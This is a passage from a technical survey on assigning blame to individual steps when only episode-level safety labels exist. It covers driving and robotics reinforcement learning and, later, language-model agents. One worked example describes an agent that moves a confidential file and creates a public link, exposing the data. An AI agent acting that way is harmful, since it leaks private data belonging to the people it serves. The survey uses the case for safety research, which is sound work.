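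A risk critic can also separate the driver's decision from outside events. Let *V*(*s*) be the probability of an unsafe ending in state *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) the probability once the car has chosen action *a*. If the state records everything relevant, the ideal credit has two parts:

$$\tilde c_t = \underbrace{\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)\big]}_{\text{decision}} + \underbrace{\big[V(s_t)-Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big]}_{\text{outside events}}$$

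The first part, the *advantage*, compares the chosen action with what the policy does on average in the same state. When a patch of ice comes into view, the rise in risk belongs to the second part. RUDDER adds the two parts together, so it attributes that rise to the action taken at that moment.

Even this separation doesn't show whether F caused any of the violations. Suppose the sensors record a slow lorry ahead in exactly the 40 drives where the car follows closely. The forecast then rises to 0.75 when the lorry appears, and F gets a decision credit of 0, even if keeping a distance would have prevented every cut-in. This happens because no recorded car kept its distance behind the lorry.

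A risk critic usually learns by temporal differences, moving each forecast towards the next one, while a sequence model fits its forecasts to the final label. The critic can learn from unfinished episodes, but only the sequence model can use earlier events that the state doesn't record.

### Fitting the total from a random sample of steps

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, took a different approach that involves no forecast. A network gives each state and action a score, and training makes the scores add up to the episode's total reward. Adding up 1,000 scores for every training example is expensive, so their method draws *K* of the *T* steps at random and scales up their sum:

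$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(R(\tau)-\frac{T}{K}\sum_{t\in I}\hat r(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2\Big]$$

Here *R*(τ) is the episode's total, *I* is the random sample of steps and r̂ is the score. Ren and colleagues prove that this loss equals the loss for the full sum plus a penalty on differences between the scores within an episode. The penalty shrinks as *K* grows. At *K* = 1, the best scores are the copied labels divided by the episode's length.

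The hundred drives show what the penalty does to F. The table gives the scores that minimize the loss exactly when the label is 1 for an unsafe drive:

| Steps sampled per drive | C | F | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| 3 (the full sum) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The method assigns no blame to F when it uses all three steps, but when it uses only two, it assigns about half as much blame to F as to X. Sampling therefore saves computation but also changes which steps get the blame.

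Yet the version with the penalty trained better policies than the version without it in most of the tasks Ren and colleagues tested, and it generally beat RUDDER and copied totals as well. The tasks used simulated walking robots that received their total reward only at the end of an episode of up to 1,000 steps. Ren and colleagues sampled 64 steps at a time and ran each method 30 times. Because there are far fewer totals than steps, many sets of scores fit the totals equally well, and the penalty selects a smooth set that is easier to learn from. A method can therefore train good policies even if it assigns blame to the wrong steps.

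These experiments used numerical totals that were sums of step rewards, but a safety label often isn't a sum of step scores. Under the any-unsafe-step rule, the drive C X X has a label of 1, but the scores in the last row of the table would add up to 2. A forecast avoids this problem because it can rise to 1 at the first X and stay there.

### Attempts to make the credits causal

Later work has tried to base the redistribution on causes. In *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) model how states and actions contribute to a hidden step reward. According to the abstract, they also prove that the hidden reward and the causal structure are identifiable. Such a proof needs assumptions beyond the episode totals, because the totals alone can leave the step rewards undetermined, as in Ren and Xie's example.

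*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a task that shows the weakness of forecasts. The agent's first action selects one of two branches. On the "skill" branch, the last action decides whether the agent earns a reward. On the "luck" branch, a coin toss decides instead, so a correct method should give the last action no credit. RUDDER and most of the other methods they compared gave it some. The advantage correctly gave it none, which fits the separation above. The paper's own method compares the outcome with simulated alternatives, so it belongs with the replay methods in the next section.

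### Redistribution-based Cost Inference

Redistribution-based Cost Inference (RCI), which Gelo and colleagues compared with per-step classifiers in August 2026, is the clearest application of forecasts to safety labels. An episode's cost *C*(τ) is 1 if the supervisor stopped it and 0 otherwise. RCI trains an LSTM to predict this cost, turns the predictions into step credits, and trains a policy on those credits with an existing offline algorithm.

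The credits are the differences above with one correction. At the last step *T*, RCI adds whatever the final forecast got wrong:

$$\tilde c_t = \hat C_t-\hat C_{t-1}+\delta_t, \qquad \delta_T = C(\tau)-\hat C_T, \qquad \delta_t = 0 \text{ for } t<T$$

Suppose the forecasts for an unsafe three-step drive are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. The differences are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and the correction adds another 0.2 to the last step, so the credits add up to 1.

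The paper's training loss compares the label only with the forecast for the complete episode. This would leave the earlier forecasts unconstrained, and a network could fit every label by checking whether the last recorded step brought the car too close to another vehicle. RUDDER avoids this by requiring a forecast of the outcome at every step. RCI builds on RUDDER, so its code may do the same, but an implementation based on the formula needs to include the earlier forecasts in the loss for them to approach frequencies such as 0.40 and 0.75.

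### A theorem that holds for any credits

Gelo and colleagues prove that the redistribution changes neither which policies satisfy the safety constraint nor which of them is best. The proof adds up the credits of one episode. Each forecast except the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum *telescopes*:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\tilde c_t = \hat C_T - 0 + \big[C(\tau)-\hat C_T\big] = C(\tau)$$

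If spreading the label over timesteps doesn't change any episode's total cost, each policy's expected total cost also stays the same, so the same policies satisfy the constraint. Each policy's Lagrangian, which subtracts a multiple of the excess cost from the reward, is also unchanged.

The forecasts cancel out of this proof, so it works for any forecasts. It would also cover a method that put the whole cost on the first step of each unsafe episode, or on a step chosen at random. Gelo and colleagues say that the result doesn't depend on accurate predictions. The proof guarantees that the redistribution leaves the problem unchanged, but it provides no evidence that any step deserves the credit it receives.

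The proof also requires credits that can depend on the whole episode so far. In the hundred drives, C gets +0.40, −0.23, −0.17 or −0.75, depending on what came before it. A critic given only the current step's type would learn the averages, which are 0.05 for C, 0.35 for F and 0.40 for X. The credits would then sum to 0.44 for the safe drive C F C and 0.49 for the unsafe drive C C X. The state in a real task contains much more than the step type, but the equality is exact only if the critic can distinguish every history that the LSTM does. Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that an ideal redistribution generally makes rewards depend on more than the current state and action.

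### What discounting does to the constraint

The theorem adds up costs without a discount, but Gelo and colleagues define a discount factor γ of less than 1 and use it in their policy-learning algorithm. At γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 counts as 0.37 at step 100 and 0.61 at step 50. Suppose a policy commits one violation per episode, always at step 100, and the limit on discounted cost is 0.5. The policy satisfies the constraint if the cost stays at step 100 but breaks it if the redistribution moves the cost to step 50. The redistribution therefore changes which policies are permitted, even though the undiscounted total is still 1.

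For RCI's credits, the direction of the change is predictable. Rearranging the discounted sum gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\tilde c_t = \gamma^T C(\tau) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\hat C_t$$

The first term is the discounted cost of the original label. The second adds a cost for every step at which the forecast was above zero. As long as no forecast is negative, discounting makes the redistributed constraint stricter. Even a safe episode can have a positive cost. If its forecast jumps from 0 to 0.8 at step 50 and falls back to 0 at step 100, its discounted cost is 0.19.

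This added cost can be useful. With γ = 0.9, the original labels of the hundred drives have an average discounted cost of 0.32, because the label arrives at the third step. The redistributed credits average 0.40, the true share of unsafe drives, because the credits after the first step average zero. This holds only if the forecasts are right for the policy being evaluated. RCI's forecasts are for the policy that made the recordings, and the new policy will behave differently.

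The simplest remedy is to leave costs undiscounted. This also suits most safety rules, since a collision at step 100 is as bad as one at step 50. RUDDER assumes γ = 1, and Li and colleagues warn that their redistributed rewards must stay undiscounted. If the algorithm requires a discount, dividing the previous forecast by γ before subtracting it from the current one preserves the discounted total. Discounting is easy to overlook because redistribution and policy training are separate programs. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026), which redistributes reward according to explanations of events, also keeps the total fixed and notes that the optimizer may discount the result afterwards.

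### How RCI performed

Gelo and colleagues tested RCI on *HighwayEnv*, a driving simulator, and *Safe-FetchReach*, in which a robot arm must reach a target without entering a spherical hazard. Policies trained only for reward produced at least some of the recordings. In *HighwayEnv*, a program stopped the episode when the car came within 0.2 units of another vehicle. Besides the two baselines described earlier, the researchers trained a policy that ignored safety.

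Gelo and colleagues say RCI reduced violations roughly fivefold, but they give the rates only in charts and don't state which baseline the figure refers to. An effect that large would be hard to explain by chance alone, and it appeared in two quite different tasks. However, the rules in both tasks depend on distance, so danger builds gradually and the forecast can detect it before a violation. A rule such as "never cross a solid line" might allow much less warning.

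The way they chose policies makes the size of the effect uncertain. For each method they tried five safety budgets, trained three policies per budget, and reported the policy with the fewest violations. The best of 15 policies will usually look better than a typical one, especially if the method's results vary a lot from run to run. All methods had the same advantage, so this doesn't explain the ranking. But someone who has only recordings can't run each candidate for hundreds of episodes to see which one crashes least, and should expect a worse result.

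The budgets, which were the 10th to 50th percentiles of the episode costs in the data, are also puzzling. If every episode costs 0 or 1, each of these percentiles is also 0 or 1, and a budget of 1 allows every episode. Yet the robot arm behaved in three distinct ways under three budgets, so the program must have computed the costs differently, perhaps with a discount.

On the highway, Gelo and colleagues found no significant difference in reward between RCI and the policy that ignored safety (*t* = 0.9962, *p* = 0.3483). These values fit a comparison with five runs per policy, which matches the five seeds in the main charts. With so few runs, the test could easily miss a substantial loss of reward. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from 1.3 times the observed difference in the opposite direction to 3.3 times in the same direction. The test is therefore consistent with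 no loss of reward, but it doesn't show that there was none.

In further highway experiments, with three seeds each, RCI reduced violations whether the recorded episodes came from the reward-driven policy, random actions or an equal mixture of both. The result with random actions is useful evidence because random driving offers few regular patterns from which to predict a violation.

In separate tests, they also moved each stopping point by up to 15 steps and flipped the labels of a random 20% of episodes. They call the flips adversarial, although the errors were not chosen to do harm. With corrupted labels, violations rose more sharply for both baselines than for RCI. A shifted stopping point puts the baseline's entire cost on what may be a harmless step, but it doesn't change the episode's label, which RCI's forecast has to fit.

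Random label flips pull the forecasts toward 0.5 without changing their order. If 20% of the labels in the hundred drives were wrong, independently of the type of drive, the forecast at F would rise from 0.44 to 0.65 instead of from 0.40 to 0.75, and F's credit would fall from 0.35 to 0.21. As with RLSF, consistent errors would do more damage.

Gelo and colleagues write in their limitations section that the credits capture "statistical, not causal, associations" and identify risky situations rather than the actions that create the hazard. This is more accurate than their claim elsewhere that the credits recover "meaningful temporal causality". The limitation matters less on the highway, where approaching another car is both a sign of a coming violation and a step towards it. Behind the slow lorry, a policy trained on the same kind of credits might learn to keep its distance and then cut in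 just as often.

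## Measure a step's effect by replaying the episode without it

An engineer with a simulator can test whether the car would still have cut in if it had kept its distance, which can't be determined from recordings alone. She restores the moment before the car began to follow closely, makes it cruise instead, and lets the same policy finish the drive. After many repetitions, she calculates a causal step credit, the difference between the rate of unsafe endings after cruising and the rate after close following.

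The recorded action needs many continuations too, since the recorded drive is only one of the ways that decision could have turned out. Suppose each action gets *n* continuations, and a share p̂_rec of them end unsafe after the recorded action and p̂_sub after the substitute. The credit and its standard error are

$$\hat\Delta_t = \hat p_{\text{rec}} - \hat p_{\text{sub}}, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{\text{rec}}(1-\hat p_{\text{rec}}) + \hat p_{\text{sub}}(1-\hat p_{\text{sub}})}{n}}$$

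### Two worlds with the same recordings

In the hundred drives, close following (F) might have led to the cutting in by boxing the car in, or a slow lorry might have led to both. Suppose the engineer returns to the 40 drives that began with cruising (C) and then F, and replaces F with C.

| Rate of unsafe endings | F boxes the car in | A lorry causes both |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives that began C F | 0.75 | 0.75 |
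| Recorded drives that began C C | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| C F drives, replayed with F | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C F drives, replayed with C | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Effect of F | 0.58 | 0 |

The recordings are identical in the two worlds, but the right fix differs. Training the car to keep its distance would prevent most of the violations in the first world and none in the second, where only the decision to cut in is worth correcting.

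The estimated effect is only as accurate as the simulator. If its programmers assumed that drivers cut in only when boxed in, the replays will show a large effect of F regardless of how real drivers behave.

### What the replays cost

At an unsafe rate of 0.5, 400 continuations per action give a standard error of 0.025 for each estimated rate and 0.035 for the difference between two actions. Testing all 400 decisions of a drive this way takes 320,000 continuations. Each covers half a drive on average, so together they equal 160,000 full drives. Halving the standard error would take four times as many continuations.

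Detecting a large effect takes far fewer replays. With 20 continuations per action, the standard error in the first world is 0.13, and the effect of 0.58 is more than four times that. An engineer can therefore test every step with a few replays and run many more only for the suspicious ones. The final estimate should use only new replays, because steps that stand out in the first test do so partly by luck.

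Another saving is to use the same random draws for both actions. Behind the lorry, if the car's choice of distance makes no difference, each pair of replays then ends the same way and the estimated effect is exactly zero. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, pair replays like this for language agents. They also replay only a random selection of decisions. A predictor gives every decision a provisional credit *d*, and each decision has a known probability *q* of a replay. If the replay happens, its result *D* corrects the prediction:

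$$\hat\Delta = d + \frac{S}{q}(D-d), \qquad \text{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{\sigma_D^2}{q} + \Big(\frac1q-1\Big)(d-\Delta)^2$$

Here *S* is 1 if the replay happens and 0 otherwise, Δ is the true effect, and σ_D² is the variance of a single replay result. The estimate is right on average even if the predictor is poor, but it can be very noisy for a single decision. With unsafe rates of 0.5, independent draws, *q* = 0.1 and a prediction that is off by 0.2, its standard deviation is 2.3, although no true effect can exceed 1. Policy training can tolerate such noise because it averages over many decisions, but an engineer investigating one accident needs a more precise estimate.

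Training can even work from a single new continuation per selected step, as in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a method for software agents.

Replay also requires returning to the same state. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) point out in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* that if a simulator can't save its state, one can repeat the recorded actions from the start, provided the environment is deterministic. Their method doesn't work if the simulator can't save its state and the environment is random. They also save time by stopping each replay after *h* steps. Under their assumptions, this leaves a relative error of about γ^*h*, or 5% after 299 steps at γ = 0.99. This shortcut doesn't suit a safety label given at the end of an episode, because a replay that stops early has no label.

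### Choices that change the answer

The credit depends on the action that replaces F. In the hundred drives, the substitutes give these effects:

| Substitute for F | F boxes the car in | A lorry causes both |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise (C) | +0.58 | 0 |
| Cut in (X) | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| C or X with equal probability | +0.17 | −0.13 |
| The policy's usual mix in that state | +0.35 | 0 |

All of these figures are correct, but each compares the step with a different substitute. Close following even lowers the risk when the substitute is cutting in at once. The most useful substitute for explaining an accident is usually what a careful driver would have done. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026), which trains robots, uses a "coach" to propose corrections. The coach can be wrong, so the method restores the simulator to the state before the mistake and tests each proposal.

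Random substitutes are easier to automate, but they can hide dangerous moments. Suppose a car has 100 possible steering actions, of which 99 are harmless and one causes a crash. A random choice then adds only 0.01 to the probability of a crash. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) discusses a similar driving example and suggests weighting the actions by the policy's probability of taking them. The same problem affects the measure in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020), under which a state is critical if the choice among uniformly random actions accounts for much of the variation in outcome.

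For policy training, the rule for choosing a substitute must not depend on the action being tested. Meng and colleagues show that otherwise the training signal gains an extra term that can push the policy in the wrong direction. For example, a bad action would look good if the program always compared it with a worse one.

A step's credit also depends on the policy that chooses the later actions, so it applies only to that continuation policy. In the first world, suppose the engineer replaces F with C in a C F X drive but keeps the recorded cut-in. The resulting drive, C C X, is still unsafe, so F appears to have no effect. F affects safety only through what the policy does afterwards, which this replay holds fixed. F would also appear harmless if a perfect driver took over after step two, because that driver would never cut in.

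Finally, the engineer has to decide whether to keep chance events the same. With new random draws for the other vehicles, the replays measure how dangerous the decision is in general. With the original draws, they test whether this particular drive would have been safe. The general rates only put bounds on the probability that it would have been. In the first world, at least 0.75 − 0.17 = 0.58 of the drives must be unsafe with F but safe with C, so cruising would have made between 78% and 100% of the unsafe C F X drives safe. Reusing the draws takes care, because if the new action makes the program draw one extra random number, every later event may get a different number.

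### When several steps cause the outcome together

Replaying one step at a time gives misleading results when the label depends on several steps combined. When the robot with a budget of 25 speeding steps speeds for 26, each of them has an effect of 1, because the episode would have been safe without it, and the effects add up to 26. If the robot speeds for 30 steps, slowing down at any one of them still leaves the episode unsafe, so every step has an effect of 0 even though the episode is worse. Such a failure is *overdetermined*, meaning that more went wrong than was needed to cause it.

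The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, divides the outcome among the steps. Begin with an episode in which every step has a safe substitute. Put the recorded actions back one at a time in random order, and note which one turns the episode unsafe. A step's Shapley value is the probability that it is the one that does so. In general, where *v*(*A*) is the outcome when only the steps in the set *A* keep their recorded actions, the value of step *i* among *m* steps is

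$$\phi_i = \sum_{A \subseteq M\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|A|!\,(m-|A|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[v(A\cup\{i\})-v(A)\big]$$

Here *M* is the set of all *m* steps. With a budget of 25, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | 26 speeding steps | 30 speeding steps |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one step at a time | 1 each | 0 each |
| Credit the step that crosses the threshold | 1 for the 26th | 1 for the 26th |
| Shapley value | 1/26 each | 1/30 each |

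The Shapley value also handles rules that combine conditions. If a rule forbids carrying a loose load at high speed, the step that takes on the load and the step that accelerates each get a value of one half.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) uses the Shapley value to divide the effect of a changed action among the agents that responded to it. It restates a 1985 theorem that only the Shapley value meets four conditions: the shares add up to the whole effect, an agent that contributes nothing gets nothing, agents that contribute equally get equal shares, and an agent's share doesn't fall when its contributions rise. The counterfactual Shapley method of Li and colleagues applies the same idea to credit assignment in reinforcement learning.

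The theorem doesn't specify which substitutes to use, and the shares depend on them. It also doesn't show that equal shares are fair. Someone might reasonably assign a larger share to the last speeding steps if the robot had information that its budget was nearly used up.

The exact calculation is rarely feasible, because even 26 steps have about 67 million subsets. Sampling random orders of the steps gives an approximation, but 100 orders of a 400-step drive require about 40,000 replays, and more if outcomes are random. Many of these replays would also combine actions that make no sense together, such as a recorded swerve around a vehicle that is no longer there.

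### Learning which steps are decisive

Several methods train a network to find the important steps, so that an engineer doesn't have to replay the episode without each one. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trains a model to predict an episode's final reward. A recurrent network summarizes the steps, and a Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, captures similarities between steps and between episodes. A linear formula then combines one number per step into the prediction, and its weights serve as importance scores. In the main version, these weights are the same for every episode, so they can show that step 150 usually matters but can't locate a dangerous lane change that happens at a different time in each drive.

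Guo and colleagues also introduced a test based on replay. The test takes a method's highest-scoring steps and finds the longest unbroken run among them. It replays the episode up to that run, substitutes random actions during it, and then lets the policy finish. The score is

$$\log\frac{\text{length of the run}}{\text{length of the episode}} - \log\frac{|\text{change in reward}|}{\text{largest possible change}}$$

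Lower scores are better. A run of steps that covers 10% of the episode and changes the reward by half the maximum scores −1.61, while a run four times as long with the same effect scores −0.22. On three games, EDGE had the best scores of the methods tested.

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses random actions during training as well. A second network, the mask, determines at each step whether the agent follows its policy or acts at random. It learns to randomize as many steps as possible while keeping the average reward unchanged, and the steps it doesn't randomize count as important. Across ten games, the masked agent's average reward differed from the original agent's by 5% on average and by 15% at most. StateMask also had the best results in ten games on a version of the EDGE test.

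*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) introduces the *Deep State Identifier*, which can be trained without the agent's actions or a simulator. One network predicts the outcome from the video frames, and another chooses which frames to keep. The second network is trained to keep few frames, while making the kept frames sufficient for the prediction and the discarded frames useless for it. In a game where an agent must fetch a key, the chosen frames matched human-marked ones with an F1 score of 80% (100% would be a perfect match). But because the method selects frames that predict the outcome, it could just as well select the first sight of the slow lorry.

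All three papers also tested their scores by forcing the agent to act at random at the steps marked as important. In the game Pong, this lowered the agent's win rate by 65 percentage points with EDGE, 85 with StateMask, and 78 to 86 with the Deep State Identifier. But when Liu and colleagues disrupted 30 randomly chosen steps instead, the win rates of three kinds of unfamiliar policy still fell by 50 to 63 points. Disrupting the steps chosen by their detector lowered those rates by only 31 to 40 points when the detector was trained on a single policy, which is worse than random, and by 77 to 85 points when it was trained on several. Scores learned from one policy may therefore be of little use once training has changed that policy.

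The results also depend heavily on the test's design. In the game You-Shall-Not-Pass, Guo and colleagues reported a 35-point drop for EDGE, while Cheng and colleagues reported a 3-point drop for the same method under a somewhat different attack. A ranking from one paper is therefore weak evidence of which method would work best on a new task.

More importantly for safety, randomizing the action at a step tests whether a mistake there would matter, even if the policy didn't make one. Suppose a car brakes hard just in time to avoid a pedestrian and later runs a red light. Random actions during the braking would change the outcome a lot, so these methods could mark the braking as highly important even though it was the right decision. An engineer who uses them to investigate a failure should therefore replay the marked steps with a safer action and check whether the outcome improves. Cheng and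 colleagues also note that StateMask can miss two steps whose effects on the reward cancel out.

Later work has mostly extended these methods. *RICE* (2024) uses StateMask's scores to improve an agent's training, and *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) extends StateMask to groups of agents that share what they learn about important states. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places EDGE and the Deep State Identifier alongside HXP, which scores actions by how much they affect whether the final state meets a chosen condition. That condition can be failure, so HXP suits safety labels. However, *Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates* (2024), which develops a variant, notes that HXP requires a model of how actions change the state. EDGE instead learns from recorded episodes.

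### Asking which action the outcome points to

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, compare how often the policy takes an action in a state with how often it turns out to have taken that action in episodes with a given outcome. If π is the first probability and *h* the second, the credit is

$$1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s, \text{outcome})}$$

The car follows closely at the second step in 40% of the hundred drives and in 75% of the unsafe ones. F therefore gets a credit of 1 − 0.40/0.75 = 0.47 for an unsafe outcome. An action that is equally common whatever the outcome gets 0. The method can learn *h* from recordings as an ordinary prediction task and needs no replay.

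Harutyunyan and colleagues describe the credit as the action's impact when everything else stays the same. This description holds only if the state contains whatever influences both the action and the outcome. If the state omits the lorry, F gets a credit of 0.47 in both worlds, although its effect is 0 in one of them. Averaged over the drives with F, counting the safe ones as 0, the credit is 0.47 × 0.75 = 0.35, which equals the effect of F in the first world compared with the policy's usual mix of actions.

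The method did well on three small tasks designed to be hard for standard algorithms. In one, the first decision determined the outcome, but the agent saw its consequence only at the end, after random rewards. The version that uses the final state performed best despite this noise. The version that uses the total reward, which is closer to a safety label, did about as well as the standard algorithm. Harutyunyan and colleagues explain that this version had to model the noise in the rewards, which would be less of a problem with a yes-or-no label.

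None of this shows that the method works on long, realistic episodes. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning *h* from limited data as an open question, and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) discusses how hard the ratio is to estimate in practice. *GraphHCA* (2026), a method for language agents, calculates the ratio directly for environments without randomness.

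### From causes to blame

Philosophers and computer scientists have long studied which events count as the *actual cause* of an outcome. In a standard example from Joseph Halpern's work, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway, so removing her throw doesn't change the outcome. Yet most people would say that Suzy broke it. Under Halpern's approach, we can remove her throw while holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. The bottle then survives, so her throw is a cause.

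The same thing can happen in a simulator that stops each drive at the first violation. If the car would have cut in later anyway, a replay without the first cut-in still ends unsafe, so the first cut-in gets zero credit even though it stopped the original drive. If the replay also excludes later cut-ins, because none took place in the original drive, the first cut-in is again identified as the cause.

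Even when the causes are settled, responsibility can be measured in several ways. Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a degree of 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing this step would alter the outcome. In the episode with 30 speeding steps, four others would have to change first, so each step has a responsibility of 1/5, compared with a Shapley value of 1/30. With 50 speeding steps, it falls to 1/25, so each violation looks less serious the more of them there are. Chockler and Halpern treat *blame* separately because it also depends on what the agent believed when it acted.

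Triantafyllou and Singla (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study these questions for several agents that each see only part of the situation. They argue that an agent's responsibility should depend on how many actual causes it took part in, and that a good measure must consider whether the agent can manipulate its own score. In their simulations, different definitions of cause led to qualitatively different judgments of responsibility. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) uses tree search to find actual causes with less computation, but neither a faster search nor more replays will settle which definition is right. An investigator dividing responsibility between a car's perception and planning software therefore has to choose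 and defend a definition first.

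## Apply the methods to language models and their agents

When the policy is a language model, the state is the text so far and an action adds to that text. The episode may be a single response, in which each *token* (a word or part of a word) is a step, or a reasoning trace, which researchers usually divide into sentences or lines. In an agent run, the model works on a task by calling tools, such as a file system, a browser or an email account. Each turn consists of reasoning, a tool call and the tool's output. The tool call is the most useful step for safety because it is the part that changes something outside the text.

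### One verdict for a whole response

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgments of its responses. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, combined it with the constrained setup used for robots and cars, with one learned model for helpfulness and another for harm. Crowdworkers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation or self-harm. They also compared pairs of answers to the same question, ranking them separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The cost model *C* gives each answer one number, and its training loss for a pair is

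$$L = -\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big)$$

Here *y*_w is the more harmful answer, *y*_l is the less harmful one, and σ converts a number into a probability. The sign *s* is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The first term pushes the score of the more harmful answer above the score of the other. The other two terms push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it.

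*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the first term makes the model give one of two harmless answers a higher cost, and lists two safe answers that a Safe RLHF cost model scored as unsafe. The first term does impose this ranking, but the other terms still push the costs of both harmless answers below zero, so the ranking alone doesn't explain those errors.

Dai and colleagues require the average cost of answers plus a margin *d* to be at most zero. They would have preferred every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but that is hard to enforce. Costs can be negative, so very harmless answers can offset harmful ones. With *d* = 0, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8 average −0.1 and satisfy the constraint.

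The last token receives the whole cost, and earlier tokens receive only a small term that keeps the model close to its starting point. The training algorithm, PPO, distinguishes one token from another only through a critic that predicts the remaining cost.

For large language models, such a critic is costly and can be unstable, as *GraphHCA* notes. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without one. The model produces a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response gets an *advantage*:

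$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Here *r*_i is the reward for response *i*. GRPO then applies this one number to every token the model wrote, as *Self-Credit* (2026) describes for agent runs. This is a form of label copying in which the label is relative to the rest of the group. Suppose safe runs get a reward of 1, unsafe runs get 0, and two of eight runs are unsafe. Every token then gets +0.58 in a safe run and −1.73 in an unsafe one. An agent that opens the right file and then emails it to a stranger gets −1.73 for both actions.

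If every run in a group has the same label, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. If one run in 100 is unsafe, this happens in 92% of groups of eight. *ThinkSafe* (2026) uses as its reward the probability of "safe" from a *guard model*, a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Two responses classified the same way can then get different rewards, but each response still gets only one reward.

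### Estimating a step's value from continuations

An unfinished text is easy to evaluate if the model can finish it many times. Math-Shepherd, from 2023, used this idea to label the steps of mathematical solutions without human help. It stops a solution after each step, samples several continuations and checks how many reach the correct answer. For safety, the estimated risk after step *t* is the share of *N* continuations that end unsafe, and the step's credit is the change in that share:

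$$\hat V_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} z_{t,j}, \qquad \tilde c_t = \hat V_t - \hat V_{t-1}$$

Here *z* is 1 if continuation *j* ends unsafe and 0 otherwise. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, give an example that suits the method. An agent finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public link. Each action looks routine, but together they expose confidential data. Suppose that 20 continuations from each point give these results:

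| Point in the run | Unsafe continuations | Estimated risk | Credit of the last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first action | 2 of 20 | 0.10 | – |
| After finding the file | 3 of 20 | 0.15 | +0.05 |
| After moving it | 12 of 20 | 0.60 | +0.45 |
| After creating the link | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | +0.40 |

The credit for finding the file has a standard error of 0.10, so it could easily be noise. The credit for moving the file is more than three times its standard error. Each credit is a change in the forecast, as in return decomposition, but here the forecast comes from new runs instead of a trained predictor.

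When a model only generates text, these credits also have a causal meaning. The model's words fully determine the next state, so no outside event can change the risk. The credit therefore compares the chosen step with what the model would usually have written at that point. In an agent run, a tool's output can also change the risk.

Math-Shepherd also has a version that accepts a step if at least one continuation succeeds. In the example, it would accept the first two actions and reject only the public link. It therefore finds the point after which the agent no longer recovers, but misses the earlier action that made the bad outcome likely.

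Rare violations are a bigger problem because they take many more continuations to measure. A few continuations are informative on a mathematics problem that the model fails half the time. But if a step doubles the risk of a violation from 1% to 2%, the difference only reaches two standard errors with about 1,200 continuations from both before and after the step.

Even in mathematics, the labels from such automatic methods are imperfect. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that they can be less reliable than labels from people or from a language model acting as a judge. Keeping only labels that several methods agree on can help.

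### Step scores from a model trained on outcomes

PRIME, a 2025 method by Cui and colleagues, needs no extra continuations. It trains a reward model on outcome labels, obtains a reward for each token from the same model, and updates it with new runs from the policy. The reward model is itself a language model, π_φ, which starts as a copy of a reference model, π_ref. Its score for a text *y* is

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

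The constant β sets the scale of the score *r*, and training fits σ(*r*) to the outcome label. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so *r* is a sum of one term per token. The sum of the terms within a step is that step's *implicit process reward*.

These rewards depend on which label counts as positive. Suppose that unsafe runs are positive, the training data come from the reference model, and the tools' outputs are predictable. The best possible fit is then a model that writes only unsafe runs, in the same proportions as the reference model does. A step's implicit reward becomes β times the logarithm of the risk after the step divided by the risk before it. If safe runs are positive, the same argument applies to the chance of a safe ending. For the run with the public link, the two versions assign blame as follows, with β = 1:

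| Action | Change in risk | Blame if unsafe runs are positive | Blame if safe runs are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the file | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Move it | 0.45 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| Create the link | 0.40 | 0.51 | unlimited |

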